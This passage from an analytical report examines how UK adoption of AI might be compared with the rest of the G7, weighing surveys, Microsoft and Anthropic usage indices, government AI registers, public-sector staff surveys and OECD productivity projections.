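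The workers' answers suggest that the BICS figure, by contrast, is too low. If firms using AI employed no more than about 45% of workers, as BICS implies for March, at least four in five of their staff would have to use generative AI to produce a national rate of 36%. That is implausible because only 15% of firms in the June survey said more than half their staff used AI in their daily work. If AI-using firms instead employed 71% of workers, the executives' figure, only about half their staff would need to use it. The true share of jobs in AI-using firms is therefore probably higher than BICS implies, though it could be below 71%. The comparison is approximate because the worker survey includes public employees and BICS does not.

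The definition of AI affects surveys of workers too. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% of nearly 10,000 German employees used AI tools, twice the rate that Bick and colleagues found for generative AI in Germany. Only 20% used them frequently. A broader definition can include software such as automatic translation, which some people would not think of as generative AI.

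Some workers also use AI without their managers knowing. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* distinguishes between AI that employers introduce and AI that employees start using on their own. A firm can truthfully report that it has not adopted AI while half its office staff use free chatbots. A firm that runs AI in its warehouse can also report that it has adopted AI, even if most of its staff never use it.

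ONS figures from mid-2026, after the pledge, show a similar gap, with 55% of employed people using AI for work or education against 35% of firms with ten or more employees. The ONS suggests this is partly because employees use AI on their own initiative, including informal or occasional use that firms do not report.

Weighting firms by employment would close part of that 20-point gap. In June, 49% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, so the weighted rate would be between 35% and about 49%. That is still below 55%, even if every employee of an AI-using firm used it. The rest of the gap must come from people using AI for study, from workers outside the industries BICS covers, or from use at firms that BICS records as having none. The ONS has not separated work from education in the 55%, so the figure cannot show how much of the gap is hidden use at work.

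These differences matter most for the pledge when someone compares different kinds of figures across countries. Britain's 71% is far above Germany's official 26%, but the matching German figure is 65%. The 43% figure for American workers is far above the 26% for British firms, but the gap between workers in the two countries is less than 7 points.

### Canada and Japan

The executive survey covers three G7 members and the worker survey covers five. Neither includes Canada or Japan, so the UK's second place in both does not prove that it was second in the G7.

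The OECD's survey of small and medium-sized firms included Canada and the UK, but it had too few responses from either to fill the gap. Even if the samples were random, a Canadian rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and a British one about 13. Japan's sample was large enough to bring its margin below 3 points. But customers of the online platforms that the OECD relied on are probably more used to digital tools than other small firms, and that bias may differ between countries.

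## What AI companies' usage records show

AI and software companies can see from their own records how people use their products, without surveying them. Microsoft and Anthropic use these records to rank countries, and the government cited both in June 2026 when it placed the UK among the top 10 to 15 countries for individual use of AI.

Microsoft and Anthropic rank the UK slightly differently within the G7. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), published in May, 42.2% of people aged 15 to 64 in the UK used generative AI between January and March 2026, the second-highest rate in the G7 after France. Anthropic took its sample nearest the pledge from 5 to 12 February and published its report on 24 March, a week after the pledge was made. Its index measures use of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, relative to each country's population. On that measure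 the UK was third in the G7 at best, behind the United States and Canada.

### From Windows data to a national percentage

Microsoft starts with the data that Windows computers send back about how people use them. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how its researchers use these data to look for visits to 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek as well as Microsoft's own Copilot. The estimate therefore covers rival AI products, but it sees them only through Windows. The basic formula is:

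share of people using AI = share of Windows users who use AI × share of people with a computer × mobile factor

The researchers first exclude anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity in a month, because people who rarely use their computer would pull the rate down. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that the 90 minutes cover all tracked activity, not just time spent on AI. Someone who works at a PC all day and opens ChatGPT once could count as a user.

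They then adjust for people who refuse to share their data. If a country's opt-in rate is above the world average, they leave its figure alone. If it is below, they blend the figure with the world average:

adjusted rate = g × (a ÷ A) + G × (1 − a ÷ A)

Here g is the rate of AI use among the country's Windows users, G is the world average, a is the country's opt-in rate and A is the world's. For example, a country where 40% of Windows users use AI, against 20% worldwide, and where people opt in at half the world rate would have an adjusted rate of 30%. Misra and colleagues say that low opt-in rates are a particular problem in parts of Europe.

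Microsoft then adjusts for people without a computer. It divides the number of active Windows devices by Windows' share of the market, to include Macs and other machines, and then by the working-age population. It rescales the result so that the country with the fewest computers per person scores 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile scores 1. The score only approximates the share of people with a computer, since a country at the 90th percentile counts as if everyone had one. If the invented country scores 0.7, its rate of AI use on computers is 21%.

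Finally, the researchers add people who use AI on phones, assuming that the ratio of phone to computer use is the same for AI as for web traffic in general. If 21% of people use AI on a computer and the country has 1.2 times as much mobile traffic as desktop traffic, then 25.2% use AI on a phone. Adding the two gives 46.2%, but this counts people who use AI on both devices twice. The researchers therefore subtract an overlap of 5.3% (21% × 25.2%), which assumes that using AI on one device is unrelated to using it on the other. The final estimate is about 41%.

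The estimate depends heavily on that last assumption. As the researchers acknowledge, people who use AI on a computer are probably more likely than others to use it on a phone. If all of them did, the estimate would be 25%.

### The UK in Microsoft's ranking

The table shows all three editions so far. Microsoft's main table leaves out Japan, so Japan's last two figures are calculated from growth rates in the text.

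| Country | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | January–March 2026 | Latest change in points | Latest growth | World rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 40.9% | 44.0% | 47.8% | 3.8 | 8.6% | 5 |
| UK | 36.4% | 38.9% | 42.2% | 3.3 | 8.5% | 8 |
| Canada | 33.5% | 35.0% | 37.3% | 2.3 | 6.6% | 15 |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 3.0 | 10.6% | 21 |
| Germany | 26.5% | 28.6% | 31.1% | 2.5 | 8.7% | 23 |
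| Italy | 25.8% | 27.8% | 30.2% | 2.4 | 8.6% | 25 |
| Japan | 16.7% | about 19% | about 22.5% | 3.4 | about 18% | 48 |

The UK ranked second on adoption level in every edition. In the latest edition, it ranked third on percentage-point change, behind France and Japan, and fourth on change in log-odds, just behind the US. It ranked sixth on proportional growth, but was within a fifth of a percentage point of Germany, France and Italy. The gap between the UK and France, the leader, grew from 4.5 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 5.6 in early 2026.

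Japan's latest rise of 3.4 points is less certain than the others. Microsoft describes it as more than three times the world average, but the world figure rose by 1.5 points, so Japan's rise was only a little over twice as large. Microsoft may have measured Japan over a different period. Japan and the UK have gained almost the same amount since the first half of 2025, about 5.7 and 5.8 points.

Microsoft attributes much of Japan's growth in AI use to models becoming better at Japanese. South Korea, which gained 6.4 points in the latest edition, had a similar surge after OpenAI released a model with much better Korean. English speakers had good chatbots from the start, so AI use will probably grow faster in some of the UK's rivals for a while, regardless of UK government policy.

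Most of the European figures grew at strangely similar rates. Of the 25 countries in Microsoft's table, 15 are in Europe, and the figures for 13 of those grew by between 8% and 9%. The 13 include countries as different as Ireland, Hungary, Denmark and Italy. Growth in the ten countries outside Europe ranged from 4% to 21%. Between the first and second halves of 2025, the figures for the same 13 European countries all grew by about 7% or 8%.

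National habits are unlikely to have changed at such similar rates twice in a row. Microsoft's adjustment for opt-outs is a more plausible explanation. If few people in these countries share their data, Microsoft's estimates for them are mostly the world average, so they rise when it does. The world average grew by 9% in the latest edition and 8% in the one before. This explanation can't be confirmed without each country's opt-in rate.

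If this is right, Microsoft's report provides very little evidence about which of the UK, France, Germany and Italy is adopting AI fastest. France gained more points than the UK mainly because it started from a higher level. The differences in level would reflect how many computers each country has and how much its people browse on phones, as well as how many people use AI.

The worker surveys are another reason to doubt the levels, because they put the US first and France fourth of the five G7 members they covered. About 72% of working-age Americans have a job, so if 43% of workers use generative AI at work, they alone make up about 31% of the working-age population. That already equals Microsoft's figure for the US, which should also include students and people who use AI only at home. In France, the same calculation gives about 19%, so another 28% or so would have to use AI only outside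 work to reach Microsoft's figure. The surveys could be wrong too, but it is unlikely that both sources are right about both countries. Both do, however, rank the UK second.

### Anthropic's index

Anthropic does not estimate how many people use AI. Its measure, the Anthropic AI Usage Index, shows whether a country uses Claude more or less than its population would suggest:

index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of working-age population

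A score of 1 means that use is in line with population. The UK's numbers for August 2025, from the first edition to compare countries, show how the formula works. That month the UK accounted for 3.2% of Claude use, as Wanyoike (2026), in *Where people use Claude AI the most*, reports. Its index was 2.67, according to Windows Central's *A new Anthropic report shows where AI is spreading fastest*. Its share of the working-age population must therefore have been about 1.2%:

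3.2% ÷ 1.2% = 2.67

The UK has only about 0.8% of the world's working-age population. Anthropic probably leaves out countries where it does not offer Claude, such as China, which raises every other country's share. The UK's index would have been nearly 4 if the base were the whole world.

The next table gives exact values, estimates or limits for the G7 countries in three editions. A dash means no estimate. The figures for France, Germany, Italy and Japan in August 2025 are estimates based on each country's share of Claude use and its approximate population. For November, *Claude AI Usage by Country*, by the blogger muratesmer (2026), gives exact values for the US and Canada. The February limits come from Anthropic's *How Australia Uses Claude* (2026), which ranks Australia seventh in the world with an index of 4.1 and names the six countries above it.

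| Country | August 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.62 | 3.69 | 4.1 or more |
| Canada | 2.91 | 3.15 | 4.1 or more |
| UK | 2.67 | about 2.7 or less | 4.1 or less |
| France | 1.8–2.3 | – | 4.1 or less |
| Japan | about 1.8 | 1.59 | 4.1 or less |
| Italy | under 1.9 | – | 4.1 or less |
| Germany | 1.5–1.8 | – | 4.1 or less |

The UK ranked third in the G7 in August 2025, clearly ahead of the other four countries. It was probably still third in February 2026, since those countries would have had only six months to overtake it.

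At least at first, the UK made less progress than the two leaders, the US and Canada. Their index scores rose between August and November, while the UK's either rose only slightly or fell. The UK's November score cannot have been above 2.7, because its total use of Claude was just below Japan's, and Japan has about 1.7 times as many people of working age.

Canada's score then rose by at least 30% between November and February, but some of that may be because Anthropic counted a larger total population. A larger total raises every country's index by the same proportion, even if nobody uses Claude any more than before. Australia had 1.6% of Claude use in February and an index of 4.1, so it had about 0.39% of the population Anthropic counted. Australia has roughly 17.5 million people of working age, which implies a total of about 4.5 billion. The UK's figures for August imply a total of about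 3.7 billion. That difference would raise every index by about a fifth. It wouldn't affect the ranking, but it makes comparing scores between the two editions unreliable.

A more basic problem with using the index to measure speed is that it is relative. If use of Claude doubled in every country, no score would change. The UK's score could fall while millions of people in Britain took up Claude, as long as use grew faster elsewhere. The index also counts conversations rather than people, so it can't distinguish one person who uses Claude 50 times a week from 50 people who each use it once.

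### Was the UK in the top 10 to 15?

The UK government based its "top 10-15" claim on both companies' figures. The claim understates the UK's position in Microsoft's report, which ranked it eighth in all three editions. The UK was only 0.1 points ahead of the Netherlands in ninth place, but 2.7 points ahead of Australia in eleventh, so its place in the top ten looks fairly secure.

The claim is plausible for Anthropic's index. Seven countries were ahead of the UK in February, so it was eighth at best. Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage* (2026) gives the total number of countries ranked as 116. The government's range suggests that the UK was somewhat lower than eighth, though ministers did not give its exact position on either list. They also wrongly described Anthropic's index as a measure of individual adoption, since it does not count individuals.

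A world ranking is a poor guide to a country's position within the G7 because small, rich countries take many of the top places. Of the seven countries above the UK on Microsoft's list, only France is in the G7. The next G7 member below the UK is Canada, in fifteenth place, so the UK could have fallen six places and still been second in the G7. On Anthropic's list, two of the top seven countries are G7 members, so the UK would have been third in the G7 if it had ranked eighth there too.

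World rankings are even worse at showing change. Germany gained 2.5 points in Microsoft's latest edition but still fell from 21st to 23rd. The US rose from 24th to 21st, but only 0.3 points separated 21st from 24th in the new table.

### Which faults distort levels and which distort changes

Usage records have advantages over surveys. They cover all seven G7 countries with one method, including Canada and Japan, which the surveys of executives and workers left out. The companies update them several times a year. The records also do not depend on what people remember or admit, so they include staff who use a chatbot without telling their employer.

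But both sources combine private and work use, and Reeves made the pledge mainly to raise productivity. According to Anthropic, 42% of conversations on Claude's website and apps in February 2026 were personal and 12% were for coursework, which leaves less than half for work. Microsoft's estimate does not separate the two. A country can therefore outrank another because its students use AI more for homework, even if its workers use it less.

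Some errors distort the level of adoption much more than its proportional growth. Microsoft assumes that Mac users behave like Windows users, and its adjustments for computers and phones could be wrong for the UK. If these problems made every UK estimate a tenth too low, the level and the percentage-point change would both be a tenth too low, but proportional growth would be correct. Similarly, Anthropic's figures understate French AI use because they leave out workers who use Mistral, a French competitor, whom Microsoft's figures include. If Mistral's market share stays the same, this omission will have little effect on France's measured proportional growth.

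National income also affects countries' levels on Anthropic's index. Anthropic's *Geography*, a summary of the August 2025 data, reports that 1% higher GDP per head is associated with an index about 0.7% higher. The American lead over the UK therefore partly reflects higher incomes, which change little from one edition to the next.

People who use a virtual private network (VPN) appear to be in another country, so British users may count as Dutch, and users in countries where Claude is unavailable may count as American. Steady VPN use mainly distorts the level of usage recorded for each country. A sudden increase would also distort changes over time, and VPN use surged in the UK in July 2025, when pornography websites had to start checking visitors' ages.

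Changes in what the companies count distort measurements of growth the most. Programmers have been moving from Claude's website to Claude Code, a tool that Anthropic records separately, so Claude use in a country with many programmers could appear to be falling when it is actually growing. The timing of the sample also affects the figures. Coursework fell from 19% of conversations in November to 12% in February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday in the week Anthropic sampled.

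Since its June 2026 edition, Anthropic has sampled usage every day instead of in single weeks, and has combined ordinary chats with Cowork, a newer product for longer tasks (Anthropic, 2026). These changes should make future editions more reliable, but they weaken any comparison with the February sample, which is the closest in time to the pledge.

The rankings have changed a lot since then. In July, *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reported that Australia had risen from seventh to first, with an index above 6. The same month, The Next Web's *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian AI research across eight institutions* reported that Canada was second only to the US, with an index above 4. These rankings cannot come from the same list, because one puts Australia first and the other puts only the US ahead of Canada. A whole country's habits are unlikely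 to have changed so much in five months.

Both companies sell AI, so they benefit when governments worry about falling behind. They have no obvious reason to favour the UK over France or Germany, but commercial interests seem to influence which countries get detailed figures. Anthropic published its study of Australia to mark the opening of its Sydney office and an agreement with the Australian government, and it published its study of Canada alongside a research donation there.

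The largest gap is data from OpenAI. The government cited none, and Microsoft's estimate includes visits to ChatGPT but does not show them separately. OpenAI has promised to share data on UK use with the government, but testing the pledge would also require the same data for the other six G7 countries. Microsoft could help more quickly by publishing each country's opt-in rate and its rate of AI use before blending, which would show how much of the UK's 42.2% comes from people in the UK.

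## Whether AI use in public services can be compared

When Reeves made her pledge, nobody could rank the G7 countries on AI use in public services, although she also wanted those services to adopt AI sooner. BICS leaves out public bodies, as do most official surveys of firms in the other six countries.

The nearest thing to a ranking is a survey of public employees in ten countries, which the research company Public First ran between 15 November and 5 December 2025. Public First published the results on 5 February 2026, according to ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026). The UK scored 47 out of 100, the highest of the five G7 members in the survey, which did not include Canada or Italy. But the score mostly reflects whether staff have the training, tools and permission to use AI, and whether they like the idea.

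### Counting tools

Ministers had no count of the AI tools in central government. Murray (2026) was asked in Parliament whether the government kept a register of its AI systems. In the 13 February reply, *Government Departments*, Murray pointed to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template that public bodies fill in to explain how and why they use an algorithmic tool. The government publishes the completed records online. Eleven days later, when asked how many AI tools were in live use, Murray said there was "no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool".

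The ATRS has been mandatory for government departments since February 2024. No law requires it, but a team must commit to publishing a record before it can get funding for a tool the rules cover.

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires departments to publish a record of a tool only if it has reached the pilot stage and either significantly influences decisions that affect the public or interacts with the public directly. This includes software that scores people's eligibility for benefits and chatbots on government websites, but not a civil servant's use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings or a chatbot for internal IT support. The ATRS therefore leaves out the everyday office use that makes up much of AI adoption in surveys of firms and workers.

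It also includes tools those surveys would leave out, because an "algorithmic tool" can be a statistical model with no AI in it. One of the policy's examples is the model that helped decide which patients to add to the Covid shielding list in 2021. Councils and most other public bodies outside central government can choose whether to publish.

The number of records more than doubled in about a year. The government had published 59 by 8 May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). By about April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website.

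The number of records rose from 6 to 59 in a year as departments caught up with a new rule, so the rise does not mean that the government was using ten times as many tools. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* says that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March of that year. Many of the records published in the second half of 2025 therefore described tools that departments already knew about in the spring.

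The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, tried to count AI projects of every kind by surveying government bodies in autumn 2023. Its report, *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), found that 37% of the 87 bodies that replied had deployed AI. These bodies, about 32 in all, had 74 uses between them, an average of just over two each. *AI not widely used in government* (Horton, 2024) reports that the survey also found 70% were piloting or planning AI. These figures were more than two years old by the time of the pledge.

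A repeat of that survey might no longer reveal much. *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI*, a trade-press article published by Compare the Cloud after the change of prime minister, reports a survey in which all 30 departments used AI, up from 81% a year earlier. Only 30% of departments had given staff a general instruction to use it. Once every department has at least one AI tool, counting departments can't show whether use is still growing.

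### Longer lists in the United States and Canada

The US and Canadian governments publish much longer lists than the UK does, but they count different things.

| | UK | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | ATRS records | Federal AI use case inventory | Federal AI Register |
| Entries | 125 (about April 2026) | 3,611 (for 2025) | 409 (November 2025) |
| Earliest stage included | Pilot | Before deployment | Exploration |
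| Tools for internal use | Only if they influence decisions about the public | Yes | Yes |
| Main exclusions | Ordinary office use, security-sensitive tools | Defence Department, intelligence agencies | AI inside low-risk commercial products |

Whether a register includes internal systems can determine whether the UK or Canada ranks higher. The US and Canada each list about ten entries per million people, and the UK about two. But *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the whole Canadian register and found that 86% of its systems were for internal use. Without those, Canada would have about 57 systems, or 1.4 per million people, which is fewer than the UK. Canada's figure under British rules would be higher than that, because some internal systems influence decisions about the public.

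Canada's register includes projects that may never come into use. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) describes entries ranging from early research to fully deployed tools. The register also leaves out virtual assistants and spell checkers built into low-risk commercial products, so like the ATRS it misses some of the most widespread uses of AI.

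The American list shows most clearly how fuller disclosure can look like greater adoption. NASA reported 18 uses of AI for 2024 and 425 for 2025, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed in any major way (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). NASA had started to include research projects that it had previously left out. Without NASA, the growth in the federal total falls from about 69% to about 50%.

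Even the total for 2024 is uncertain. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the list grew by 105%, from 1,757 entries. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the growth at 69%, which implies that the 2024 list had about 2,140 entries. Late additions to the 2024 list may explain the difference. Brookings also found that nearly 60% of the uses whose stage was listed were pilots or had not started.

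The US government released its combined list on 14 April 2026, four weeks after the pledge, although agencies had been publishing their own lists since January. An earlier audit, GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), also found rapid growth, with reported uses at 11 agencies rising from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

Some of this growth is probably real. Brookings found that 26 agencies reported more uses in 2025 than in 2024, and nine reported for the first time. But every entry on the list counts equally, so a chatbot given to thousands of employees adds no more to the total than a trial by one small team. A White House budget official said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees.

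### Asking public employees

Surveys of staff avoid most of these problems because they can count people instead of tools and ask the same questions in every country. Public First's Global AI Adoption Index for Public Services surveyed 3,335 public employees in the UK, the US, Germany, France, Japan, Brazil, South Africa, India, Singapore and Saudi Arabia. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, commissioned the work, and Google, which sells AI to governments, sponsored it.

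The UK sample had 345 people, of whom 149 worked in local or regional government, 136 in national government and 60 elsewhere in the public sector. Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption*, a factsheet on the UK results, gives a score for each of the five indicators:

| Indicator | What it covers | UK score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasm | Whether staff feel positive about AI at work | 47 |
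| Education | Whether they feel trained and confident | 51 |
| Empowerment | Whether they have clear permission and support from leaders | 49 |
| Enablement | Whether they have suitable tools and technical help | 47 |
| Embedding | Whether AI is part of everyday work | 42 |

The overall score is the plain average of the five. The UK came sixth of the ten countries with 47, followed by the US with 45, Germany with 44, Japan with 43 and France with 42.

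Only the embedding score comes close to measuring use, and it was the UK's lowest. A country could raise its overall score by making staff more optimistic, even if they used AI no more than before. Public First's *Methodology* accordingly describes the index as an assessment of "the conditions for AI adoption".

The order of the G7 countries is also uncertain. With 345 respondents, a percentage near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way at the usual 95% confidence level:

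1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 345) = 0.053

For percentages, the margin of error on the gap between the UK and a country with 300 respondents is nearly 8 points. The index scores are averages, so their margin depends on how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation was 20 points in each country, the margin on the gap between two countries would be about 3 points. The UK's lead over the US and Germany could then be due to chance, but its 5-point lead over France probably would not be.

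Those calculations assume random samples, but Public First recruited people from paid online panels, which may attract people who are keener to use new software. Euronews (2026) reported that 74% of respondents across the ten countries used AI.

People in different countries may also answer surveys differently, which could affect the scores. The five G7 countries surveyed took the bottom five places, behind Saudi Arabia, India, Singapore, South Africa and Brazil. India scored 58, though it ranks low on Anthropic's index. Its public services may really be ahead of Britain's, but its online panels may also over-represent well-educated city workers, and people there may be more hopeful about AI.

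Public First's more specific findings suggest that AI use in the British public sector was widespread but shallow. Six in ten UK respondents said AI use had increased over the past year, but only 26% used it to improve how their work was organised, and only 17% used it for advanced or technical tasks. More than half had received no AI training, and about two in five were unsure what they were allowed to use AI for.

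### A much larger British survey

The UK government's survey of its own staff is about a thousand times the size of Public First's British sample. The *Civil Service People Survey 2025* (2026) received 343,961 replies from 102 organisations, a response rate of 59%. The fieldwork ran from 23 September to 21 October 2025, and the results came out in late February 2026, according to *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026).

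For the first time, the survey asked civil servants how much time they thought AI tools had saved them. In the typical organisation, 27% said an hour or more a week. The share was 57% in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 22% in HM Revenue and Customs and in the Department for Work and Pensions, and 6.5% in the Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service.

The 27% is the median score of the 102 organisations, so a small agency affects it as much as a large department. Two of the biggest departments scored 22%, so the share of all civil servants may have been lower. Sampling error hardly matters with so many replies, but nonresponse does. If 27% of those who replied had saved an hour and the rate among those who didn't reply was 10 points lower, the overall rate would be about 23%.

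The 27% is not an adoption rate either, because it excludes someone who uses AI every day and saves 40 minutes a week. The share of civil servants using AI was probably higher. The survey also leaves out nurses, teachers and council staff, who work in the services that most people use. For the pledge, the survey will be most useful if it is repeated, because asking the same question in later years would show whether AI adoption in the British civil service is speeding up. Ranking the civil service within the G7 would require the other governments to ask their own staff the same question.

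### The teacher survey that England left

The best international data on AI use in public services are about teachers. The OECD's Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS) asked them about AI in 2024. According to the OECD's *What is TALIS?*, each country surveys a representative sample of about 4,000 teachers in 200 schools at each level of education it covers.

Teachers in the same school tend to resemble one another, so a sample of 4,000 teachers drawn by school is less informative than 4,000 chosen separately. If the correlation within schools is a modest 0.05, the margin of error on a rate of 25% is still only about 2 percentage points.

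Yanatma (2025) reports in *How are teachers in Europe using AI in the classroom* that 14% of lower secondary teachers in France had used AI for teaching or to help students learn in the previous 12 months, compared with 25% in Italy and an OECD average of 36%. The OECD's *Teaching for today's world* puts the rate in Japan below 20%. The United States and the Canadian province of Alberta also took part in the survey.

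Germany did not take part in the 2024 round of TALIS, and neither did any part of the UK. England had taken part before, but Dickens reports in *DfE pulls out of major TALIS survey to reduce considerable workload burden* that its education department withdrew from the 2024 round and said this would reduce workload. As with the Eurostat survey of firms, the UK is missing from one of the few sources that could have compared it directly with several G7 rivals.

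The teacher survey would still have been an imperfect guide to March 2026, because its data were about two years old and France has since begun training teachers nationwide in AI. The question also did not cover how often teachers used AI. France's rate in the survey was low, yet Microsoft's usage records put the country first in the G7 for AI use across the whole working-age population. If both figures are right, a country can lead on AI use in general while its schools lag.

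### Readiness and use

International organisations and consultancies also rank governments on how prepared they are for digital technology and AI. Examples are the OECD's Digital Government Index and the Government AI Readiness Index from the British consultancy Oxford Insights. Such rankings draw largely on national strategies, rules, data and infrastructure. They cover many countries, and good preparation may well lead to more use later. But a government can publish a strategy and appoint a chief AI officer without many of its employees using AI.

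Public First credits the UK with clear national strategies and strong central institutions for digital government, but found that these did not consistently lead to confident, routine use of AI by staff. Publishing records under the transparency standard would likewise count in the UK's favour on a measure of good governance without increasing use of the tools they describe.

Staff can also use AI before their organisation is ready for it, as British family doctors (GPs) do. Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that 25% of GPs used generative AI in their clinical work in 2025, up from 20% a year earlier. 95% had received no professional training in it, and 85% said their employer had not encouraged them to use it. A readiness score based on training and official support would have missed most of this adoption.

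A list of official tools would also undercount AI use. Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* reports that 28% of 2,108 GPs used AI tools in their clinical practice. Of all the GPs surveyed, 13% used only tools their practice provided, 11% used only tools they had obtained themselves, and 4% used both. Counting only the tools practices provided would therefore miss about two in five users.

### Measuring both use and effect

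*Ambient AI in Primary Care* surveyed 1,003 GPs in August 2025 about both the use and the effect of ambient scribes, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. The survey ran through Doctors.net.uk, an online network for doctors. Of the GPs surveyed, 14% used a scribe, 39% intended to start soon and 46% had no plans to. About 80% of the 141 users reported gains in efficiency.

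Ministers can learn more from this survey than from an entry on a register, because it gives a rate of use and some idea of whether the tool helps. With 1,003 replies, the margin of error on the 14% is about 2 points, if the GPs on the network are typical of others. For the 80%, which is based on the 141 users, it is nearly 7 points.

The evidence about the effect of scribes is weaker than the evidence about their use. The GPs judged the benefits themselves, and those who expected a scribe to help were probably the first to get one. The results would also look better because doctors who had given up their scribe would not be among the current users. A stronger test would assign scribes to some practices at random and compare how long doctors in both groups spent on notes.

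Even if a time saving were proven, what the NHS gained from it would still be unclear, because the output of public services is difficult to measure. A doctor who spends less time on notes might see another patient, hold longer appointments or go home on time.

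## Whether productivity data could test the pledge

Ministers wanted fast adoption because they expected it to raise productivity. But economists had found only small effects from AI by March 2026, so a faster rise in British productivity might not be good evidence that the pledge had succeeded. Bick and colleagues estimated from their early 2026 survey of workers that AI was saving 2.3% of working hours in the United States and 1.4% in Europe. Yotzov and colleagues found that 89% of executives had seen no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years.

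Effects this small are hard to find in national statistics, which also reflect everything else that happens in an economy. Comparing countries is harder still, because it depends on the difference between two small effects.

### Output per hour in the G7

Labour productivity is output per hour worked:

labour productivity = output, adjusted for inflation ÷ total hours worked

To compare productivity levels, economists convert each country's output into a common currency, adjusting for differences in prices. On the OECD figures available in March 2026, the United States was first in the G7, followed by Germany and France. The UK was fourth, roughly a fifth below the US. Italy and Canada were somewhat lower, and Japan was at about 60% of the US level. These differences built up over decades, so they don't show which country was adopting AI fastest.

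Growth is more relevant, but the American lead in growth also began long before ChatGPT, so another year of faster US growth would not prove that American firms were adopting AI faster. According to Bick and colleagues, output per hour rose by 85% in the US between 1995 and 2025 and by 29% in the euro area, which includes Germany, France and Italy. That is about 2.1% a year compared with 0.9%. British productivity grew by only about half a percent a year after the 2008 financial crisis. In November 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official forecaster, cut its assumption for future growth by 0.3 percentage points, to 1% a year.

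A particular weakness of the British figures is that hours worked come mainly from the Labour Force Survey, in which the ONS questions households about their jobs. So few people replied in 2023 that the ONS suspended its main estimates from the survey that October. It brought them back in 2024 but still advised caution in using them. If the survey overstated hours by 1% one year and measured them correctly the next, productivity growth would look a percentage point higher than it was.

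### How the OECD estimated the gain

Ministers took their estimate of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year from OECD economists. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, projected the effect of AI over ten years by multiplying three numbers for each industry:

gain in efficiency = gain per task × share of tasks AI can speed up × rise in the share of firms using AI

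The economists estimated the gain per task from experiments that compared people working with and without AI. The gains ranged from about 14% in customer service to 56% in coding. The economists averaged the most precise estimates and used 30% for every industry.

The second number, which economists call exposure, comes from an American database that breaks occupations down into tasks. Researchers rated each task by whether AI could make it significantly faster. In finance, IT, publishing and professional services, AI could do this for 50% to 80% of tasks, depending on whether the language models of 2023 are used alone or with extra software built on top of them. In farming, mining and construction, the share is 10% to 30%. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* warns that researchers have done little to check exposure indices against real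 outcomes.

The economists counted a firm as an adopter only if it used AI regularly in its core business. They assumed that AI use would spread as earlier technologies had. The OECD's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the historical rise in adoption at 23 percentage points for electricity, 40 for computers and the internet, and 60 for mobile phones.

In an invented example, AI can speed up 60% of tasks in finance and 20% in construction, and adoption rises by 40 percentage points in both. Over ten years, productivity rises by 7.2% in finance (0.30 × 0.60 × 0.40) and 2.4% in construction. If industries like finance make up 23% of the economy and the rest resembles construction, productivity across the whole economy rises by 3.5%. If their share is 15%, it rises by 3.1%.

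The actual calculation is more complicated because industries buy from one another and demand for their products changes. If AI makes legal work much cheaper but clients don't want much more of it, the whole economy gains less. The economists also convert efficiency into output per hour, which rises further because firms invest more when capital becomes more productive. Their earlier paper on the US, *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), converted an efficiency gain of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year into a labour productivity gain of 0.4 to 0.9 points.

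The table shows the main results. The adoption ranges apply to groups of countries, so a single country's range may be narrower.

| Country | Share of economy in the five most exposed industries | Projected adoption in 2034 | Gain in productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | about 23% | 30–60% | 0.4–1.3 |
| United States | about 25% | 30–60% | 0.4–1.3 |
| Canada | 15–25% | 30–60% | from 0.2–0.4 to 0.8–1.3 |
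| Germany | about 15% | 30–60% | from 0.2–0.4 to 0.8–1.3 |
| France | 15–25% | 15–50% | from 0.2–0.4 to 0.8–1.3 |
| Italy | about 15% | 15–50% | 0.2–0.8 |
| Japan | about 15% | 15–50% | 0.2–0.8 |

Other economists have reached very different results with similar methods. Filippucci and colleagues cite estimates from 0.1 to about 1 percentage point a year. The low estimates come from assuming slow adoption and the AI of 2023, and the high ones from assuming fast adoption and more capable software.

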